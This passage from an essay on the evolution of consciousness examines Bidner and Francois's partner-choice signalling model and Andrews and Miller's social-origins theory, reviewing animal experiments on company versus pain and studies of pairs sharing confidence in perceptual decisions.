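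The payoff condition allows cooperators and cheats to coexist. As cooperators become more common, everyone gets better partners. If cheats benefit more from this than cooperators do, they catch up, and the cooperators don't completely replace them. Otherwise, any advantage the cooperators have persists or grows as they spread, and one type dies out.

This condition fails even in a standard laboratory version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each partner can give up 3 so that the other gains 6. A cooperative partner is then worth 6 whether or not the other person cooperates, so *q* cannot rise above 1. The condition fits jobs where a second person's effort adds little, such as keeping watch at night. A partner who stays awake is worth more to someone who sleeps than to someone who is also on watch.

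Proposition 2 concerns F(1), the cost of faking the simplest possible inner life. Write d₁ for u(1,1) − u(1,0) and d₀ for u(0,1) − u(0,0). Then *q* can rise above 1 only if F(1) lies between

L = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] × d₀/d₁ + B(1) × (d₀ − d₁)/d₁

and

U = u(0,1) − u(1,1).

In the example L is about 1.87 and U is 3, so a faking cost of 2 falls between them. If the faking cost were 1.5, cheats would go on faking until the chance of getting a cooperator fell to 30%. Even then a cooperator would average only 1.9 and a cheat 2, so cooperators would die out. People with *q* = 1 would be 0.3 worse off because their inner life did nothing for them, and *q* would stay at 0. If F and B still rose by 0.3 and 0.2 per level, people with *q* = 6 would be 0.70 better off than people with no inner life, but evolution would never reach *q* = 6 because the first step makes people worse off.

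If F(1) were 3.5, a faker among cooperators would get 3.5 while they got 4, and cheats would die out at *q* = 1. The net gain would be 1.7 at *q* = 1 and 1.5 at *q* = 2, so evolution would stop at 1. These barely conscious people would be better off than the people with *q* = 4 in the table. In this model a rich inner life is a defence against cheats, and people don't need it if a lower *q* is enough to get rid of them.

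The lower limit also raises a question about how consciousness could have started. Bidner and Francois remark that a cheat could easily copy cooperators who could say only that they felt bad. But people with *q* = 1 have just one label, and in the example copying them must reduce a cheat's payoff by at least 1.87, when the whole gain from two people cooperating instead of cheating is 2. The limit is lower if being cheated does a cooperator little harm, but it would still help to explain why even the simplest inner life was already hard to fake.

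Proposition 3 is that, if the payoff condition holds, some combination of positive costs will take *q* to any level. In the example, if F and B started at 2 and 0.3 but rose by only 0.01 per level, *q* would reach 101 and stop there, because faking would then cost 3, enough to eliminate the cheats. So the model can produce an inner life as complex as a human one. Whether our ancestors' inner life evolved this way depends on costs that nobody has measured.

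### Private experiences and unrelated partners

Bidner and Francois argue that their theory also explains why experiences are private. If people could see each other's inner lives, cheats could not pose as cooperators, and cooperators would find each other directly. An inner life would then be a burden with no benefit, and selection would remove it. An inner life that evolved for choosing partners must therefore be hidden.

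This argument works only if people could recognise cooperators in some other way, in which case they would have no use for an inner life. If they recognised cooperators *by* their visible inner lives, losing those would make the two types indistinguishable again. Visible experiences are much like experiences that are too hard to fake, and in the example with F(1) at 3.5 such experiences do evolve, though only to *q* = 1. The model therefore implies only that *rich* experiences must be private.

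The argument for a second feature is more secure. Cooperators and cheats must have different experiences of at least some events, because if both felt the same about cheating, describing the feeling would not help others tell them apart. The explanations for other features are looser. For instance, people may have a single stream of consciousness because they have only one mouth and could not keep up with reporting two streams.

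The model also implies that a population with no cooperators will have no consciousness, because labels bring a net benefit only by helping cooperators find partners. Bidner and Francois conclude that any conscious species must include a substantial proportion of individuals who make sacrifices for unrelated partners. In their essay, they say that amoebas, which do not cooperate socially, and insects, which in their view cooperate only with close kin, are unlikely to be conscious. They think humans may be the only conscious species. Cooperation between unrelated animals does not prove that they are conscious, because they can also cooperate for other reasons, such as expecting to meet again.

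The prediction depends on the assumption that experience has no other use. Bidner and Francois give labels no effect on how well anyone finds food or avoids injury, so in their model a solitary animal cannot benefit from them. If pain helps an animal protect a wound, pain could evolve in a species whose members meet only to mate. The model cannot settle whether such animals do have feelings, because that question requires evidence about animals.

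Pain is an awkward case for the theory. A cooperator and a cheat who touch the same hot stove presumably feel much the same thing, so the burn does not show which of them can be trusted. Bidner and Francois reply that people need many experiences in common before they can compare the ones that differ. To tell you how she felt about cheating someone, a cooperator must first get you to understand the situation she was in. That is true, but it seems enough for both of you to know that the stove was hot and who left it on, and it is less clear why the burn also has to hurt.

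### Whether cheats can fake cheaply

The theory also requires that faking continue to carry a penalty. Suppose a mutant in the *q* = 4 population could describe a cooperator's inner life without any penalty. Before biological costs, he would average 6.75, while everyone else would get 3.85. His descendants would spread quickly and the cooperators would disappear. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) raise this problem for Frank's theory in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, and it applies here too.

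Bidner and Francois have a partial answer. In their model, the same brain states produce both a person's behaviour and his experiences, so a mutant with all of a cooperator's brain states would also cooperate. Koliofotis defends Frank's idea similarly, arguing that one emotion causes both the good behaviour and its visible sign, so evolution cannot remove the behaviour without changing the sign. But people often feel guilty about cheating and cheat anyway. Such a person can describe guilt accurately from experience and still be a bad partner.

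Bidner and Francois cite experiments in which people who hid or misreported their emotions became more physically aroused and felt worse. This suggests that faking is a strain, but not that the strain is enough to keep cheats in check. Studies also provide little evidence that people can spot cheats. Manson and colleagues had groups of three students, all strangers, chat for ten minutes, then play an unannounced prisoner's dilemma for money and guess how each of the others had played against them. The students guessed correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. If anything, they expected more cooperation from people who scored high on callousness and manipulation.

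Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, describe the earlier research as mixed. In their own experiment, people around the world guessed how students had played a similar game, and their guesses beat chance. But people who watched a short video did no better than those who saw a photograph, and seeing the player's face helped no more than knowing only the player's gender. So the guessers were probably not picking up signs of feeling that a cheat would struggle to fake.

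Neither experiment is a fair test of Bidner and Francois's theory, because small talk and a few seconds of video reveal little about anyone's inner life. A better test would have strangers question each other at length about times they had cheated or been tempted to. If the theory is right, cooperators would then be easier to recognise, and cheats would find it harder than cooperators would to answer the questions convincingly.

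### A creature that signals without feeling

A more basic objection is that the model would give the same results without feeling, even if every assumption about costs is correct. Imagine a creature that has all of a human cooperator's labels but feels nothing. When it cheats a partner, its brain enters a particular state and labels it. Nobody else can see the label, but the creature can report it in as much detail as a person describing guilt. A cheat would find that report just as hard to fake. The creature would find equally good partners and leave as many young, so every number in the table would stay the same.

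The model does not rule this creature out. Individuals with *q* = 0 cannot signal because they have no labels, but this creature has many. The mechanism that keeps signals honest does not depend on feeling either. In a simulation of microbes described in *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024), liars almost never become established, because sending the signal reduces their fitness but not that of cooperators.

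The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had raised the same objection in an unpublished manuscript, *The evolution of consciousness* (1999), where he proposed that people choose mates partly by comparing how they each react to the same events. He answered that nobody could seriously believe that someone they had loved and lived with for years felt nothing. He may well be right, but his answer explains only how people come to believe in each other's feelings and leaves open what the feelings do.

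Bidner and Francois raise the same objection to other theories. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to the brain making information available to many of its systems at once. Bidner and Francois say this explains why sharing information is useful, but not why anyone experiences it. By their own standard, a theory must show either that experience itself improves fitness or that experience necessarily accompanies something that does.

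One of their examples makes it doubtful that they meet this standard. They imagine a cooperator who sees red when someone cheats either her or a stranger, and a cheat who sees red only when he is the victim. To recognise a fellow cooperator, you need to know that she has the same experience in both situations, but not what her red is like. They argue that experiences are so hard to put into words because conveying exactly what red is like would not help anyone choose a partner. But if it makes no difference what her red is like, it is hard to see why it has to be like anything.

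In reply, Bidner and Francois accept that no function seems to require experience. They ask instead what a faculty would have to be like if it evolved to help cooperators find each other by sharing their experiences. It would have to be private and to differ between cooperators and cheats, and human consciousness meets both conditions. This gives the theory some support as an account of what inner states are for, but no reason to think the states are felt, because unfelt labels would have to meet the same conditions. In their essay, they concede that they have not proved that social dilemmas make consciousness necessary, only that something much like it will evolve under certain conditions.

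They could give a stronger reply by taking their definition literally. If an experience is just a label, a creature with all the labels has all the experiences, so an unfeeling signaller is impossible. But then only the definition connects the model to experience, and a global workspace theorist could just as easily define experience as widely shared information. The definition also seems too broad, since a laptop that labels its own internal states would count as having experiences. Without this definition, the model offers a reason why cooperators might have evolved detailed information about their own reactions that they could report to others, which is closer to what Block calls access consciousness.

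## Evidence from animals: did feeling begin as a way to keep groups together?

Bidner and Francois suspect that humans are the only conscious species. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, trace consciousness back more than 500 million years, to sea animals that had only recently evolved muscles. They too think its original benefit was social, but their theory is about sentience and doesn't involve talking or choosing honest partners. They propose that an animal felt bad when it lost its group and good when it rejoined them, so it stayed close.

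### How company came to matter

Andrews and Miller start with animals that lived together without feeling anything. Many animals before the Cambrian period lived fixed to the sea bed, and volcanic ash preserved a whole community of them at Mistaken Point in Newfoundland. They stayed near their neighbours because they could hardly move. Other animals of the time moved slowly and responded directly to their surroundings, so two in the same current would behave similarly.

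This changed in the Cambrian explosion, about 530 million years ago, when many new kinds of animal appeared. Muscles let them move faster, and eyes that formed images let them hunt at a distance. Nerve cells now came between sensing and moving, so an animal could draw on a memory or delay its response. Two neighbours with different memories might react differently to the same smell, so animals could no longer stay together just by reacting alike. Groups risked breaking up at a time when new predators made it more dangerous to be alone.

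Andrews and Miller think feeling solved this problem. Suppose an animal darts after prey and loses the others. If being apart feels bad, it has a reason to swim back and to watch them more closely afterwards. The animal also feels bad when the others don't move as it expected, so it corrects its course, and over time it may learn to predict them better. An animal that didn't mind being alone would be more likely to lose its group and get eaten.

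They leave open how the first feeling arose, but they suggest which brain circuit produced it. A moving animal has to allow for its own movement, or the world would seem to turn whenever the animal did. Early brains therefore probably had a circuit that fed information about the animal's actions back into its senses. A chance duplication of genes may have created a spare copy of this circuit, which then gave rise to awareness, and selection kept the copy because of its social benefits.

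This is a claim about how consciousness began, and in some ways a modest one. Andrews and Miller accept that consciousness now has many functions besides social ones, so they expect that a species that gave up social life altogether would stay conscious. They also don't claim that social life is necessary for consciousness, since consciousness might have begun differently on another planet. Their argument doesn't need the constitutive claim, although their invitation to think of consciousness as "primarily a capacity of social systems" sounds like it.

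Andrews and Miller also reverse Humphrey's order of events. Humphrey thought that animals came to understand others by observing themselves. Andrews and Miller think that feelings were at first about other animals, and that self-awareness came later, possibly much later.

### Flocking without feeling

Andrews and Miller use bacteria, which form cooperative groups and presumably feel nothing, to show that group living is older than feeling. Bacteria therefore don't count against their theory, which depends on whether animals that move quickly and unpredictably need feelings to stay together.

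A simple calculation shows why unpredictable neighbours are a problem. Suppose that at each moment an animal closes a fraction *k* of the gap between itself and its neighbour. The gap then changes by a random amount, typically *s* body lengths, because one of them has darted off. In the long run the typical gap is

D = *s* / √(*k*(2 − *k*)).

For slow animals, *s* might be 1 and *k* might be 0.1, which gives a typical gap of 2.3 body lengths. If muscles double *s*, the gap doubles to 4.6. The animals can return it to 2.3 by closing about half the gap each time instead of a tenth. But if *s* rises to 4, even an animal that closes the whole gap every time will typically be 4 body lengths away. It can get closer only by anticipating where its neighbour will go.

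So simple rules were plausibly no longer enough for faster animals, which had to predict one another. But the calculation gives the same result whether an animal closes the gap because it feels lonely or because a circuit without feeling turns it around.

Computer simulations show the same thing on a larger scale. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks with three rules. Each simulated bird avoided crowding its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and moved towards the middle of the group around it. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues used a simpler rule, in which each particle took the average direction of its neighbours, plus a random error. The particles ended up moving the same way when the error was small, but lost any common direction when it was large. This loss of order is much like the breakdown that Andrews and Miller describe,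 but crowding the particles closer together was enough to reverse it.

Simple rules also seem to work for some animals that learn and remember well. Researchers who photographed starling flocks over Rome concluded in 2008 that each bird responds mainly to its nearest six or seven neighbours. However, such rules describe how a starling flies once it is in a flock, not why a starling on its own looks for others. Andrews and Miller could reply that the purpose of the feeling is to make it do so. They argue that animals had to care about their companions before they would put effort into predicting their behaviour.

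Something has to make an animal seek company, but it may not have to be a feeling. Engineers can train a robot to stay close to its group by lowering a score whenever it leaves, and the robot will not mind being alone. Bidner and Francois faced the same difficulty, that the behavior could occur without feeling, with the creature that signals without feeling. Other accounts of why feeling first evolved face it too, so it is no reason to prefer them to the social account.

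### From burns to loneliness

Andrews and Miller also build on an argument that William James based on the match between what harms an animal and what feels bad to it. James imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating, and wrote that it would live for four or five minutes if the pleasure led it to put its head under water.

More serious damage also tends to hurt more. But James and his contemporaries were thinking of bodily pains. The writer Grant Allen's list of pains included ulcers, broken nails and the effects of too much cayenne pepper. Andrews and Miller point out that he left out all social pains, such as the death of a child or desertion by a lover.

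They then argue that if feeling first spread because it kept groups together, separation should be among the worst things an animal can feel. They add that animals do seem to have a deep need for company and to benefit greatly from it, and conclude that it would be quite a coincidence if consciousness had not been an early adaptation for keeping groups together.

But the match could also arise because selection adjusts feelings to whatever endangers a species now. An infant monkey alone in a forest will soon die, so we would expect separation to terrify it even if its distant ancestors at first felt only injuries. Feathers likewise came to suit flight after first evolving for other uses. James's argument therefore gives good reason to think that the pain of separation has a function in animals that need company, but it cannot show that this pain came first.

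### What animals give up for company

Andrews and Miller say in their abstract that animals in "a wide range of species" prefer bodily pain to social pain. The best way to show this is to make an animal choose between being hurt and being alone, but most of the experiments they cite did not do that.

The most famous work is by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who took infant monkeys from their mothers and gave them two substitutes, one of bare wire and one with a soft cloth cover. In an experiment he reported in 1958, four infants got milk from the wire substitute and four from the cloth one. Both groups spent far more time on the cloth one, which shows that they did not cling just to get food. But neither substitute was a companion, and the infants gave up little by clinging to the cloth, because they could visit the wire one for a drink and come back. Infants that had only a wire substitute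 developed psychological problems, but this, like the fate of chimpanzees reared alone, is evidence about the effects of upbringing.

In other experiments, hamsters pushed heavy doors to reach another hamster, and mice chose a cagemate over nesting material. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than get food in a way that gave another monkey a shock. This was a considerable sacrifice, but the hungry monkeys were not choosing between their own pain and isolation. They may simply have found the other monkey's distress unpleasant to watch. Andrews and Miller also mention that fruit flies preferred healthy food to alcohol after social and sexual contact, but that study was about sexual deprivation, so it may show more about mating than about company.

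Andrews and Miller also say that rats prefer social contact to chocolate. They cite *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, in which Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested whether a drug that reduces anxiety would also make rats less helpful. Each rat spent an hour a day for 12 days in an arena with a plastic tube that it could open from outside. Of the rats given salt water instead of the drug, 16 had a cagemate in the tube and 8 had five chocolate chips. On average, the rats with a cagemate opened the tube on 4 days, and those with chocolate opened it on 2.

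None of these rats had to choose between a cagemate and chocolate. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues instead compared the two rewards by measuring how much opening the tube one day encouraged a rat to open it the next. A cagemate seemed to encourage the salt-water rats more than chocolate did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05).

An earlier experiment came closer to offering a choice. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) gave each of nine rats two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day the rats opened both equally quickly, and the experimenters judged the two rewards to be "on a par". But a rat could have both, so freeing the cagemate first meant little more than a short delay and perhaps the loss of some chocolate. The freed cagemate ate 1.5 of the five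 chips on average.

This result has become more impressive in retelling. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) discusses an adapted version in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before turning to the chocolate. When Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, tested rats that really were hungry, they opened the tube fastest for food. The rats were slower to open it for a cagemate, whom they freed when they were no longer hungry, and slowest when it was empty. Blystad and colleagues think hunger probably explains why food came first.

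It is also unclear whether opening the tube shows that a rat wants company. In 2011 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats kept freeing a cagemate even when it could only leave into a separate arena. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* treats this as evidence that the rats wanted to help and not just to have contact. Some of the behaviour may also be habit, since *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* (2020) describes rats that kept opening the tube after it was empty.

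In *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*, Kalamari, Kentrop and colleagues (2021) measured the desire for company more directly by making rats press a lever more and more times to reach a partner. The rats worked harder for a partner that could move freely than for a trapped one, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They worked harder still for sucrose, though they were on reduced rations during that test.

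How much rats value company also depends on the alternative and how much work it takes to get. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (2025) describes rats that could press one lever for alcohol or another for company. When each required one press, the rats chose alcohol about 80% of the time. When alcohol required 24 presses and company still required one, they took about equal amounts of both. In 2018, the neuroscientist Marco Venniro and his colleagues reported that rats overwhelmingly chose company when the alternative was heroin or methamphetamine.

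Only one of the experiments that Andrews and Miller cite made animals choose between company and avoiding pain. In 2006 Rebecca Dunlop, Sarah Millsopp and Peter Laming gave trout and goldfish electric shocks in one part of a tank. Trout accepted increasingly strong shocks to approach a companion, but goldfish did not, which is surprising because goldfish readily form shoals. Practical Fishkeeping's *Goldfish remember pain* adds that goldfish avoided that part of the tank for at least a day and that trout returned to it more often.

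The table shows what each group of animals gained and what it cost them.

| Animals | What they gained | What it cost them | Pain to themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant monkeys | A soft substitute mother | Time with one that gave milk | No |
| Hamsters | Another hamster | Effort | No |
| Mice | A cagemate | Nesting material | No |
| Rats (2011) | A freed cagemate and chocolate | Effort and some of the chocolate | No |
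| Rats (2016) | A freed cagemate or chocolate, in separate groups | Effort | No |
| Rhesus monkeys | No shock for another monkey | Food | No |
| Trout | A companion | Shocks | Yes |
| Goldfish | Safety from shocks | A companion | Yes |

So the evidence that animals prefer bodily pain to isolation comes from one species, and a second species in the same experiment did the opposite. Researchers also disagree about whether trout feel the shocks. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* argues that animals can learn to avoid harmful stimuli without feeling pain. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (2026) takes the opposite view, partly because fish have brain structures that correspond to the mammalian cortex and seem to be involved in emotion.

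In the body of their paper, Andrews and Miller conclude more carefully that animals value company enough to go without food or shelter for a time. The experiments support this for several species, at least when the animals are not very hungry. But this claim is much weaker than the "widespread preference for physical pain over social pain" in their conclusion.

### Octopuses and other loners

Most octopuses live alone, yet there is good evidence that they feel pain. In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid and kept them in the part of a tank they had liked best. Afterwards they avoided that part. They also came to prefer a place where she had given them a local anaesthetic. Octopuses that received only salt water showed neither change.

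Andrews and Miller can accept all this, because the ancestors of octopuses may have been social, and feeling may have taken on other uses after octopuses began to live alone. They also think biologists exaggerate how solitary animals like octopuses are, and mention a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where octopuses live close together.

A bigger problem is that the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans probably lived before the Cambrian explosion. If both inherited feeling from that ancestor, feeling is older than the crisis that supposedly gave it a use. Andrews and Miller allow for this, because they say only that consciousness had no adaptive function before then. But a trait with no function could easily have disappeared, so they would need to explain why this one lasted.

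Feeling may instead have evolved separately in the ancestors of octopuses and in ours, as eyes with lenses did. It could still have served the same purpose in both, because many kinds of animal would have faced unpredictable neighbours at the same time. But Andrews and Miller argue that consciousness is probably old because it is widespread, and this inference is much weaker if consciousness evolved more than once. Feeling could also have spread for different reasons in the two lines.

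Andrews and Miller define sociality so broadly that hardly any animal that moves about is asocial, which makes it hard to find one that could count against their theory. Their definition includes occasional contact at a distance and regular dealings with other species, so a tiger that reads its rivals' scent marks is social, and perhaps so is a shrimp that cleans fish. But the benefit their theory needs is keeping a group together, and a scent mark does not do that.

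### Other ideas about what feeling was first for

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, also place the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian, but they connect it with learning. Many animals can learn that a touch comes before a shock. Jablonka and Ginsburg are interested in a more powerful ability, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can do all of the following:

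- learn about new combinations of features, for example that a red, round fruit is good if it has one smell and bad if it has another;
- change its mind about the value of something when conditions change;
- connect two events even if there is a gap between them;
- use what it has already learned as the basis for learning something else.

Jablonka and Ginsburg took their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the simplest possible living things. He listed the features that most scientists thought were together sufficient for life, then looked for one ability that a system could have only if it had them all. Jablonka and Ginsburg similarly listed eight features of consciousness, including unified perception, flexible values and a distinction between self and other. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight, and that the processes behind them constitute basic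 experience.

In this account, feeling helps an individual animal adapt to whatever it meets in its lifetime. Social effects came later, when conscious animals began to choose mates and respond to one another's signals, which made those signals more elaborate. Andrews and Miller agree that flexible behaviour was important, but they think it mattered because it made companions hard to predict.

The two accounts may also differ on which animals feel anything. Andrews and Miller suggest studying consciousness in nematode worms because the worms are social. Jablonka and Ginsburg would first ask whether nematodes can learn in this open-ended way, which in their model takes several layers of connected processing. If nematodes avoid isolation but can learn only simple associations, Andrews and Miller would have some reason to think the worms feel lonely, but Jablonka and Ginsburg would have no reason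 to think the worms feel anything.

Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch propose that feelings work as a common currency for competing needs. If hunger, cold, danger and being alone all feel bad to different degrees, an animal can compare them on a single scale, much as people use money to compare the value of a coat and a meal.

Animals also weigh one need against another when company is not involved. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025) reviews experiments in which hermit crabs received shocks inside their shells. The crabs weighed avoiding the shocks against keeping a type of shell they liked. The trout made a similar trade-off between avoiding shocks and staying near a companion, so the best experiment for the social theory fits Brown and Birch's theory just as well. The trout clearly cared about company, but we can't tell from their choice which need their ancestors felt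 first.

The philosophers Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor propose that the earliest kind of consciousness was an alarm. When an animal's life is in danger, pain or fear puts its whole body on alert and makes it flee or freeze. This would help even an animal that had never met another of its kind. The alarm theory also requires less of early animals than the social theory does, because an animal only has to detect damage to its own body to feel an injury, but to miss its companions it must somehow register that they are absent.

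The history of pain detection supports this idea less than one might expect. Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors split early from those of most other vertebrates. *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (2013) reports that lampreys' nerves for detecting harm seem primitive compared with their other senses, whereas trout and other bony fish have well-developed nerves for this. If the earliest vertebrates were like lampreys, they may have seen and smelled well before they were good at detecting injuries. But little is known about how lampreys respond to harm, and their nerves may have become simpler since that split. The alarm theory also has to explain why the alarm is felt, since the burnt cook's hand pulled away before she felt anything.

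Feeling may also have evolved for other reasons. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, mention fast monitoring of the surroundings and the enjoyment of beauty in a mate. They suggest that social coordination may explain access consciousness, but list other functions for experience itself. On this view, feelings might have evolved for something else before early animals in groups needed to share and use information about one another.

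The social theory is unusually specific among these ideas because it requires the first feelings to have been about company. Animals probably began to care about food, injury and company at about the same time, and none of the experiments shows that company came first.

### Two proposed tests

Andrews and Miller propose two ways of testing their theory. If consciousness evolved to keep groups together, animals should notice social cues more readily than other cues, even in species that seem solitary. For example, a picture of another animal should be harder to hide than other pictures by flashing a second picture straight after it, and animals should learn social cues faster or remember them longer. Humans tend to look at other people's eyes and notice emotional faces quickly, which fits part of this prediction, but most of the evidence comes from humans and other mammals.

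A positive result would be hard to interpret. Even a solitary animal has to find mates and avoid rivals, so selection would favour attention to other members of its species whatever the original function of feeling was. A fairer test would compare the animal's attention to its own species with its attention to things that matter just as much to it, such as food or predators. Under most of the rival accounts, it would be surprising if octopuses noticed a harmless octopus faster than a dangerous eel.

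The other test is whether animals treat lifeless things as if they were alive and had goals. People do this when they watch cartoons of moving triangles and see one chasing another. Charles Darwin described a dog that growled whenever the wind moved an open parasol, and in experiments dogs have responded to moving objects as if they were animate. However, Andrews and Miller report that in a 2021 study, rhesus monkeys showed no sign of attributing goals to moving shapes. They point out that shapes on a screen may mean little to some species.

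Darwin's dog is a poor example of a wish for company, because it seems to have taken the parasol for an intruder. An animal that mistakes a snake for a branch may be killed, whereas the reverse mistake only frightens it briefly. Animals should therefore be quick to see living things everywhere, even if they have no use for companions.

Andrews and Miller rest their argument from James on a comparison between pain and company, but neither test makes an animal choose between the two. Methods for such a test already exist. In *Social familiarity and reinforcement value*, Schulingkamp, Wan and Hackenberg (2023) let female rats press a lever to spend 10, 30 or 60 seconds with another rat, and raised the number of presses required for each visit. The rats visited less as the requirement rose, and visits fell at much the same rate for cagemates as for other rats. Experimenters could use mild shocks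 instead of lever presses, with food as a comparison, and repeat the test in social and solitary species. If even solitary animals accepted more pain for company than for food when hungry, that would support the theory in a way that James's argument cannot.

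## Experiments on groups that share judgements and reasons

Unlike rats and trout, which can show that they want company, people can tell a companion how sure they are of what they saw and give reasons for what they think. Several scientists propose that these abilities exist because they help people decide and act together. Experiments can test part of this idea by letting people share their judgements in some conditions and not in others.

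### Two people and a faint target

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs of people look for a faint target. Two displays flashed one after the other, each for 85 milliseconds. Each showed six striped patches in a circle, and one display contained the target, a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person first chose a display without consulting the other. The partners then saw each other's choices, and if they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Finally, they learned the correct answer.

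The task gets easier as the contrast between the odd patch and the others increases. A more sensitive person's share of correct answers rises more steeply with this contrast, so Bahrami and colleagues used the steepness to measure sensitivity. They measured the sensitivity of each pair's joint answers the same way, then repeated the experiment with some changes.

| Condition | Number of pairs | Did pairs beat their better member? |
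|---|---|---|
| Talk and feedback | 15 | Yes |
| Talk and feedback, with noise secretly added to some displays | 11 | Yes when both partners had equally clear displays, but not reliably when one had a noisier display |
| Feedback but no talk | 14 | No |
| Talk but no feedback | 11 | Yes |

In the condition without talk, partners still saw each other's choices and learned who had been right. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide. Knowing a partner's choice and past record did not let these pairs outperform their better member, but pairs who talked outperformed theirs even when they were never told whether they were right.

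### What confidence adds

Bahrami and colleagues think that partners gain by telling each other how confident they are. In their model, someone's confidence depends on how strong the signal seems compared with the usual random noise in that person's perception. If two people have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the signal contributes s₁ to the first person's confidence and s₂ to the second's, in suitable units, while the noise in each is 1. A pair that adds the two together has a signal of s₁ + s₂. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the noise grows only to √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

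s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reach a joint sensitivity of 1.8/√2, or about 1.27, which is above the better partner's 1. But partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92, so the better one would do better alone. The weaker partner's confidence adds as much noise as the stronger partner's but less than a third as much signal. If the stronger partner's sensitivity is 1 and the weaker partner's is *r*, the pair matches its better member when (1 + *r*)/√2 = 1, which gives *r* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

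Bahrami and colleagues compared this model with three others.

| What guides the joint answer | Pair's sensitivity | Partners with 1 and 0.8 | Partners with 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss whenever they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| The choice of whoever has been right more often | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both partners' confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
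| What each partner saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The last two models make almost the same prediction for well-matched partners, so Bahrami and colleagues added noise to some displays. When one partner was less than about 0.4 times as sensitive as the other, most pairs did worse than their better member, as the confidence model predicts. Bahrami and colleagues accept that partners may have shared more than their confidence and used it badly. The noise also changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so nobody could have learned when to discount a partner's opinion.

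Partners may not need words to agree. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (2024) describes how people moving an object together can reach agreement through their movements. It cites work in which partners connected by touch agreed faster than partners who talked, and were no less accurate.

### When two heads are no better than one

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Dyadic interaction enhances sensitivity and shifts decision criterion* (2026), people working alone noticed 53% of changes and pairs noticed 70%, with false alarms at about 1% for both. The 22 pairs were also more sensitive than their better members. But in *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (2020), which used a task like Bahrami and colleagues', four pairs did at least as well as their better member and three did worse. Seven pairs are too few to refute the original result,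 but the experiment did not convincingly replicate it.

*Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* (Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested smell, which people find hard to describe. Twenty pairs sniffed scented pens, answered separately and then agreed on a joint answer. Pairs scored higher than the average of their two members but, overall, no higher than the better one. When only one partner was right, the pair chose the right answer 72% of the time in telling smells apart and 64% of the time in naming them. When both were wrong, talking almost never helped.

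The confidence model predicts that well-matched partners will gain more, and the smell study gives this some support. Partners whose scores had been similar weeks earlier gained more at telling smells apart, but not at naming them. Partners whose scores were similar on the day did gain more at naming smells. However, similarity and gain that day were both calculated from the better partner's score, so a lucky score by that partner would make the two look less similar and their gain look smaller.

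A pair could avoid talking by always taking the more confident partner's answer. According to *Does interaction matter?* (2014), this rule works as well as discussion when partners are about equally reliable, but discussion works better when they are not. People seem to judge how far to trust each other's confidence, which the rule leaves out.

People in groups don't weigh each other's opinions very well. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) describes an "equality bias", a tendency in small groups to give everyone's opinion the same weight. In experiments like Bahrami and colleagues', better partners give the weaker partner's opinion too much weight, and weaker partners give the better partner's too little, according to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* (2016).

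Confidence can also mislead both partners. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which working together made people more confident but no more accurate. It also cites experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which people were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so pairs that relied on confidence did worse than individuals.

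In Blanchard and colleagues' own experiment, 105 pairs answered general knowledge questions. Partners sometimes talked and sometimes only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. Talking improved accuracy the most overall, and pairs with at least one habitually confident member gained more from talking than from seeing ratings. Partners' confidence also became more alike when they talked, but this did not explain why their answers improved. Questioning each other's reasons may have helped more.

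### Why people can say how sure they are

Animals can use their own uncertainty without language. When rats, monkeys and pigeons are allowed to skip a test, they are more likely to do so if it is hard. In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) divide metacognition into two systems to try to explain why humans can also put their uncertainty into words.

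System 1 metacognition works automatically within one individual. For example, if the brain cells that register the length of a line respond inconsistently, the brain can give less weight to its estimate of the length. Skilled typists slow down after mistakes they don't know they have made. This system is probably common among animals.

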